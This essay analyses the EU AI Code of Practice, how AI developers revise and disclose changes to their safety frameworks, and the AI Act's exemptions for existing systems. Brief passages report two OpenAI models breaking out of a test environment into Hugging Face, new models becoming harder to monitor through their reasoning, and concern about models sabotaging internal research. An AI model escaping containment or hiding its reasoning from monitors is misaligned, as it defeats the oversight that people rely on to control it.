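A signatory must finish its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then reassesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or the signatory is no longer following it. Reasons include a serious incident with a similar model, a safeguard that has become less effective, and a planned change in how the signatory develops models.

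In the assessment, the company must judge whether its procedures suit both its present models and those it expects to develop, sell or use over the next 12 months. It must also list every time it departed from the framework, give the reasons, and plan remedies if it might do so again.

Every update to a company's framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it internally, but it doesn't need permission to make the change. A company that raises one of its danger thresholds on a Monday, for example, has until the following Monday to hand over the new version. The AI Office can still object that the new framework is not state-of-the-art, but by then the company may already be working under it.

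### How good an evaluation has to be

The chapter's appendix on evaluations requires results to be accurate in the test setting (internal validity), to be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and to be reproducible by other researchers. The glossary suggests ways to show each of these. For internal validity, they include using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, and respecting the marker strings in evaluators' question files. A developer that ignores those strings would find it harder to defend its results.

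Developers must also try hard to bring out what the model can do. At a minimum, their tests must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools it will have in real products. This partly addresses the harness problem seen with ARC-AGI-3, because a developer that tested for dangerous abilities without the settings it uses in its own products would probably be breaking the code. Developers must also improve their harnesses whenever attackers' tools improve.

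The evaluators need enough time, computing power and access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is close enough to one already assessed. The company may not store or analyse these evaluators' test runs without permission, which in theory protects held-out test items.

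All this goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that would no longer be true. For its most capable models, the company sends an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model's abilities haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. It has to update the report sooner if something materially undermines its reasoning, and one listed example is a material improvement in evaluation methods.

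Suppose a developer launches a model in January after it solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, below the developer's threshold of 50%. In April, researchers publish a harness with which similar models solve twice as many. Under version locking, the January result would stand, but under the code, the developer has good reason to doubt it and must reassess the model within "a reasonable amount of time". If the model now solves 60%, the developer may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

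### When an earlier assessment carries over

Companies release many variants of their models, and a complete set of new tests for each would often teach them little. The chapter therefore lightens the work for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the company compares with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time. The new model qualifies for a given risk if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
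- the new model scores no higher than the reference on quick, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially raise the risk.

The company can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly reports too. It still has to run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report. The most capable new models will rarely qualify, since they usually score higher than their predecessors, so the rule probably helps most with smaller and cheaper versions.

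A reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the code's process, as long as the company knows it well and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose the reference model scores 40 on a hacking benchmark and each successor scores 2 points more. If every successor can become the reference for the next, the fifth one scores 50, although each step looked minor. The chapter requires a reference to have completed the full assessment, but doesn't specify whether a partial assessment counts. If the AI Office decides it doesn't, the company has to compare the fifth successor with the original, and the 10-point rise is hard to call minor.

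A reference can also lose its status, for example after someone finds a way around its safeguards. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped. This works like a sunset date, except that nobody can know the date in advance.

### Developers' forecasts

Under the code, developers also give the regulator advance notice. Signatories must divide each main risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and signatories must state its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on joint forecasts with other developers.

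In a hypothetical case, a company's best model is in tier 2 for cyberattacks, and the company puts the chance of reaching tier 3 at 20% by June 2027 and 60% by December 2027. Its framework calls for much stronger protection against theft of the weights in tier 3, and that protection would take nine months to build. To be ready if it reaches tier 3 as early as June 2027, the company has to start building by September 2026. The AI Office can ask in October 2026 whether the company has started.

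The Model Report adds a shorter-range forecast. It describes how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how later models may differ in ability and behaviour, and which new safeguards it plans.

These forecasts aren't binding. According to the chapter's preamble, information about future plans may change, and the chapter sets no penalty for a forecast that turns out wrong. A developer that expects an early date to cause trouble has a reason to name a later one. The chapter does call for companies to set safety margins that allow for the past accuracy of similar assessments, and since frameworks carry dates and version numbers, the AI Office could check old estimates against what happened. The public mostly can't, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

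### How the code itself can change

When the code came out, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review it on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies could plan. They wanted to allow emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in very rare cases. They also asked the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

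The Commission took up much of this in its opinion of August 2025. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission expects the AI Office to coordinate updates to the code at least every two years, and new technology, new risks or experience with enforcement can prompt them. Counting from the opinion, the first update is due by August 2027. Updates can be more frequent, so companies aren't guaranteed two years without a change.

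Guidance from the AI Office can change what the code requires between versions. The chapter's preamble says that signatories should read the chapter together with any such guidance, so a new guideline can settle the meaning of a disputed word.

The European Commission has also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a research report that interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. It uses the usual methods of legal interpretation (ordinary meaning, surrounding law and purpose) and compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. The report came out on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began, so companies had to organise themselves without it.

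### Approval without a presumption of conformity

In 2025, lawyers expected the Commission to approve the code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would have given it general validity across the EU, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The amending regulation of July 2026 removed that option. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the Act's duties, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. Providers can rely on a code that passes this assessment.

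The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that legislators saw no strict need for a formal act because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The change probably makes a revised code easier to approve but gives it somewhat less legal weight.

The code's list of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, likewise states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company can cite the code in its defence, but the AI Office may still find that the company broke the law.

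A presumption of conformity would in any case help a company less here than it helps the maker of a recruitment tool built to a cited standard. The company would first have to show that it had followed the code, and therefore that its evaluations were state of the art, and any dispute with the AI Office would usually be about that.

### A year without enforcement

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year in between as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

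The Commission also assured signatories that if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not treat them as having broken the code and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act" during the first year, according to a statement quoted by Verfassungsblog (2025). This gave companies a reason to sign early and made up for some of the preparation time they had lost because the code arrived late.

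Companies had lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcement, according to Verfassungsblog, but the date for the model rules did not change. Legislators had postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The model rules already had a usable text, though it was late and loosely worded, so a delay was harder to justify.

When the grace year ended, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, as Gao (高, 2026) set out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

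Gao also describes how OpenAI confirmed in July 2026, in the last weeks of the grace year, that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone then for failing to report one.

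The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the requests were harder than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggested. The AI Office evidently expected companies to have used the year to check whether the rules covered them, prepare their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or meet the aims of its three chapters another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such companies before the AI Office and has an interest in their taking the requests seriously, but this also gave him a direct view of the change from the supervision before August, which he describes as very cooperative.

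By November the questions had become more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If a company monitors its model by reading the model's written reasoning, and new models reveal less there, a method that was state of the art in 2025 may no longer meet the standard.

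In an open letter summarised in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. The concern applies especially to the forecasts and the comparisons with reference models, where the company supplies both the evidence and the judgement.

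### Guesswork or obsolescence

Developers can reasonably complain that the code's wording is unclear. METR (2025) drafted a model framework for the code and marked the places where it had to interpret the text, including the basic requirement that a framework contain "a high-level description" of the company's risk procedures. METR specialises in studying these frameworks, so a company new to the subject will have to interpret much more. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI asked for more guidance on identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluations.

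Companies can reduce the guesswork by talking to the AI Office, as many seem to have done in the grace year. But private answers help only the company that asked, and large developers can more easily afford staff for these talks.

The code was left open-ended partly as a concession to developers. According to LexisNexis, the March 2025 draft dropped key performance indicators and moved from prescriptive rules towards results. The Commission acknowledged in its opinion on the code that the final version had no such indicators, but considered its reporting commitments adequate for the time being. Benifei said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had "obtained important concessions", and he and other members of Parliament alleged that the Commission had let late changes weaken the provisions on risk assessment and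 public transparency. Loose wording can leave cautious companies unsure whether they have done enough and let less cautious ones do less.

The case against exact wording is still strong for tests. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, and a model reached a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in less time than the code's two-year review cycle. If the drafters had written a SWE-bench score into the code in July 2025, developers would have been working to a discredited measure by February 2026.

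The AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk could become outdated in the same way. The chapter's drafters pointed out that it covered only a handful of models when the Act passed but could cover hundreds within a few years, far more than the few frontier models they had in mind. The precise number let developers know whether their models were covered, but it was on course to cover many that it shouldn't. The drafters asked the Commission to raise the threshold, find other measures, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk.

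Not everything ages at that speed, and the chapter is exact about many things that don't.

| Subject | Exact | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Reassess at least every 12 months; give the AI Office updates within five business days | Content must be "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Model Report | Usually every six months for the most capable models | Sooner if something "materially" undermines its reasoning |
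| Incidents | First report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Level of detail "appropriate" to the severity |
| Stored model weights | At least 256-bit encryption | Another measure that achieves the same objective |

The rule on stored weights is a useful middle course. A company that wants certainty can follow the listed measure, and one with a better method can use that instead and explain why it works equally well. The commitment on responsibility inside the company similarly states a general duty and then describes a detailed allocation of roles that counts as fulfilling it.

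The Commission's October report still concentrated on that same measure because it most needed clarification, even though it was already one of the most detailed in the chapter. More exact wording would probably have spared developers some guesses about procedure, but they could not have learned from it in 2025 how to test a model in 2027. For that they need dated examples of evaluations that the AI Office has accepted or rejected, which can go out of date without making the code outdated too.

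## How developers revise their own safety frameworks

A company that publishes a frontier safety framework can also rewrite it, and may want to do so just before a model triggers an expensive safeguard. The company may have learned that the safeguard was a mistake, or it may find the safeguard inconvenient. Outsiders can rarely tell which from the new text alone, so it matters who approves a change and how early and fully the company announces it.

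### Who can change a framework

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog. The public may therefore learn of a change only on the day it takes effect.

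*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers report changes to their safety frameworks, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have explained their revisions in changelogs or blog posts published at the same time as the new text. DeepMind's 2025 revision made its framework less clear about who makes decisions by replacing three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

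Developers can loosen some commitments in response to competitors without revising their frameworks. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Since 2025, DeepMind has been able to consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

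Anthropic's commitments instead apply only if competitors are behind or are careful themselves. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. If Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless, neither condition holds, so the policy doesn't oblige it to delay.

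Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report that contains it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this safeguard.

OpenAI began to revise its safety framework just as the framework's highest danger level became relevant. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and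 needed stronger safeguards. A company learns a lot about a rule when it first has to apply it, so this is a natural time for a rewrite, but it is also when the company has the most to gain from loosening the rule.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy matched capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels, which were sets of required safeguards. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became too capable for Anthropic's current security, the company would pause training until it had better security. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

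Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained the change. He had wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards urgently, test practices that could later become law, and spread agreement about the risks. He never considered a voluntary pause a core goal, and he thinks it was a mistake to let people believe that Anthropic's commitments were binding.

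Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. For example, ASL-3 called for filters that users could not easily trick into allowing help with chemical or biological weapons. Making the filters work required effort from many teams that had other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without the policy.

The results for security were mixed. The company put a lot of effort into a few measures, such as limiting how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

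People generally understood the next levels to require protecting model weights against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the corresponding capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

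Anthropic would have to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, which also gave it a strong incentive to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure on the risk assessments, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would probably look alarmist, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

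Version 3 relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. It can change these goals but promises to try not to lower one just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate staff well enough, though he calls this an open question.

One early result supports him. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged the result, and it was moderately confident of success from the start.

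The strongest criticism of version 3 is that Anthropic had led people to expect a binding policy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told people to hold the company to the published thresholds. The commenter accepted that the text had always allowed revisions but still considered the change a broken promise. The commenter had also predicted that Anthropic would weaken the next level's security requirement before having to meet it, and recalled employees dismissing the prediction.

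Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that any loosening is wrong. That is reasonable for someone who can see the company's evidence and knows its motives. Outsiders see much less, and if a commitment lasts only until it becomes hard to keep, they have little reason to treat it as more than a current intention.

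### Changes made as a rule starts to apply

Karnofsky wanted to change the policy well before the higher thresholds applied, because he thought dropping commitments at the last moment would look much worse. He had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, and people outside his team commented privately on previews. The public got the final text on the day it took effect.

Anthropic had made a smaller change at much shorter notice the year before. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3. Under the new version, the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

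Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the model. For automated AI research, it was more worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company. It published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the timing. He thinks much of the value of a published safety policy comes from letting outsiders comment and press for improvements before it applies, which they can't do if the company changes the policy just as it takes effect. He thought a reasonable company might sometimes have to do this, but that people should consider it somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation. He doubted Anthropic's reasoning about the automated research threshold, and the company had not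 explained why the change came so late.

One reply to Greenblatt is that companies often understand a risk best just before they have to deal with it, so an honest developer would sometimes lower a requirement late. That is true, but a developer under commercial pressure would do the same, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. A period for public comment would give outsiders time to examine the developer's reasons.

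Anthropic has also kept revising its threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and their efficiency each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

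Version 3.4 dealt with another ambiguity in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old rate. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to detect runaway acceleration.

The new definition took effect on 8 July, a week before the company assessed its models for its August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the new definition in a section on changes to the policy, but a reader comparing the August assessment with an earlier one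 has to allow for a different threshold as well as different models.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

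Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the corresponding threshold could have forced a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has crossed the threshold and the Risk Report covering it is heavily redacted. Crossing the threshold may also trigger the company's commitments about competitors. Karnofsky predicted that milder consequences would make such admissions easier, and the November announcement fits that prediction. It also supports his critics' concern, because the company had to do very little as a result of the admission.

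On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's voluntary steps to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't hold it to a commitment about when to resume if it hasn't made one.

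### What developers leave out of their changelogs

Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured whether developers across the industry usually tell readers what they have changed, which arguments about single revisions don't show. Zhu collected the published versions of 12 developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. From these he chose 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the newer version.

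He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision. A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment, or a clearly identified group containing it, had changed in this direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment or the group but not the direction or substance. It is silent if the account does not mention it even in that general way. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify, and it comes in two forms:

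strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog describes four properly, covers three with the line "we updated our security requirements", and omits three. The omission rate is 60% if the three vaguely described changes count as omitted (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

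The real figures are close to that. In the eight pairs for which the developer had published an account, Zhu found 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%, 95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%, interval 26 to 35%) on the lenient one.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
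| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

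The last column excludes new commitments but includes those moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which did not publish an account of any of its revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. One of these revisions replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers on a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

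Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its safety framework runs to more than 14,000 words and explains why the company loosened its commitments, but 58 of the 86 changes were undisclosed on the strict reading. The account does not mention that Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 had already softened the commitment to pause, and its changelog did not mention this. Version 1.0 called for a pause if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures, while version 2.0 allowed temporary substitutes for missing safeguards.

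Developers sometimes make a change sound better than it is. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revised threshold for automated research no longer mentioned a doubling of progress compared with 2020–2024. It referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The old wording would have made it easier for a developer to tell in advance when the threshold applied.

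Developers openly disclosed unwelcome changes in other changelogs. Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a model at the "high" risk level had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

A developer can also change a framework's text without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file that had the same number but no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to a particular version needs to keep a copy of the file.

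Across all 12 pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of these changes (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That share excludes 173 new commitments and falls to 48% if they are counted as strengthenings. Neither figure measures whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a promise to pause counts the same as a promise to update a document.

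On the strict reading, developers made 70% of weakenings silently (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, though some of these contain only two or four strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear that they had loosened something than that they had tightened it.

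Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to conceal this. People who write changelogs may be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on, but the effect on a reader who relies on the changelog is the same either way.

### How reliable the figures are

The main weakness of the study is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. He wrote the rules, made the final decisions in disputed cases and expected a particular result. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and the later checks also used Claude models. Their agreement shows that different models apply Zhu's rules similarly, but they could all make the same mistakes. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.

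The models' codes agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a developer had announced them. On the second question, agreement for two other Claude models on a sample of 50 commitments was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Using their answers would not change the headline figure much, though, since their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's own codes.

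The strict rate is better evidence than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because he moved changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. A human team could plausibly arrive at a quite different lenient rate.

The rate of silent changes also depends on the unit of counting. If a changelog describes a whole section in one line, splitting that section into more commitments increases the number of changes counted as silent. When Zhu counted sections instead and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

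Eight pairs are also too few to show which kind of account works best. Prose accounts had a strict rate of 70% and lists had a rate of 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is no comparable figure for other regulated industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

### Explaining a change and listing it

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define the term. The EU code also requires a changelog, but developers send the full update to the regulator. Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, so its rules on revisions are probably similar.

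A justification can meet such a duty and still leave readers unsure what has changed. A company could write that it had made its security requirements more flexible because the threats had changed, without mentioning that it had dropped four of the requirements. Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had made accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

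Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, with its own itemised changelog, and has promised to publish justifications within 30 days. But by the time of Zhu's study, it had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers could not check the listed changes against the old text.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this requirement. According to Zhu's records, Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions between 2024 and July 2026, but not for the rewrite that became version 3.0. Anthropic's policy page lists the versions with redlines beside the smaller updates (Anthropic, 2026), so redlines are evidently not very hard to produce.

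A redline also has limits. Zhu traced the full redline for Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not properly announced. But it marked spelling and date changes in the same way, and readers could not tell from it whether those two material changes made the policy stricter or looser. After a complete rewrite, a redline may show little more than one document crossed out and another inserted. A list is more useful then, although somebody has to decide which old commitment corresponds to which new one.

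The company would make that decision and judge which changes were material. A regulator could check a sample by comparing the two texts, as Zhu did. Developers might also respond by writing vaguer commitments, which they could reinterpret later without changing the wording. The duty would then produce short, accurate lists but less informative frameworks.

### Would notice beforehand do more?

Even a complete list of changes can be published too late. Suppose a company drops a safeguard on 1 March and releases a model without it on 10 March. Under a 30-day rule like California's, it has until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons. Even if it also has to list every change, readers may not learn what it dropped until three weeks after the release.

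Suppose the company has to announce any loosening of its safety framework 30 days before it takes effect. If it announces the change on 1 March, the old safeguard applies until 31 March, so the company can release the model with that safeguard or wait until then. Employees, customers, researchers and regulators can use the 30 days to look for mistakes in the company's reasoning. If they don't persuade the company, it can still go ahead with the change.

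Advance notice would have addressed Greenblatt's complaint about version 2.2 better than a duty to list changes. Anthropic had already published a redline showing exactly what it had altered, but readers had no chance to respond before the change took effect.

The rule should apply only to loosening, since a company that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its safeguards the same day. A regulator would therefore need something like Zhu's list to know the direction of each change. Of the 230 changes that Zhu counted as weakenings, 54 also strengthened something. Treating these mixed changes as loosening would be cautious but would slow some improvements.

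Companies would also need an exception for safeguards that turn out to do harm, such as a filter that stops doctors from getting help during an outbreak. They could drop such a safeguard immediately if they explained why and gave the regulator their evidence. Without that condition, a company could drop any inconvenient safeguard by claiming it was harmful.

No developer in Zhu's study has tested a rule like this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Karnofsky's experience is some reason for caution, because he found the old policy too hard to change and a waiting period would make changes harder. But he spent about a year on the rewrite, so another month would have added little. The delay would be a greater burden for a company that discovered a problem days before a launch.

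Neither duty would apply when a framework's existing terms allow the developer to loosen a commitment. If OpenAI reduces its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without them, it may still be following its framework and have no revision to list. A notice rule would have to cover the use of such clauses as well as changes to the text.

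## Exempting systems that already exist

The EU AI Act exempts many systems that are already in use when a new requirement takes effect, some for a few months and some indefinitely. *Article 111*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the provision as amended in July 2026.

| Already on the EU market | Cut-off date | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private users | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | After a significant change in design |
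| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |
| AI components of the EU's large IT systems, such as its visa database | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic images, sound, video or text | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark their output |

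A recruitment tool that only private companies use can therefore stay exempt for as long as its maker doesn't change the design. The exemption also covers the companies that use the tool, because it applies to "operators". In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, that term includes deployers, which are organisations that use a system in their work. So an employer with an exempt tool doesn't have to follow the Act's rules on using high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee them.

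The Act's bans, including the new one on non-consensual intimate images that started on 2 December 2026, still apply to exempt high-risk systems.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules but kept the 2030 deadline for existing systems made for public authorities. Makers of these systems would originally have had four years to comply after the rules started. They now have 32 months for listed uses and 24 months for regulated products.

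The exemption for general-purpose models has no condition about design, but it ends two years after the duties began. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, so the exemption does not cover it.

The European Union requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The shortest exemption, which has already ended, gave providers of older systems four extra months to comply. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, the extra time was meant to let them adapt without disrupting the market.

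### Two identical recruitment systems

Suppose two companies have built identical tools for ranking job applicants. One supplies its first EU customer on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. The high-risk rules start on 2 December.

| | First supplied on 1 December 2027 | First supplied on 3 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before sale | Not required | Required |
| Sales to new private customers in 2029 | Allowed without an assessment, if the design is unchanged | Allowed because the tool complies |
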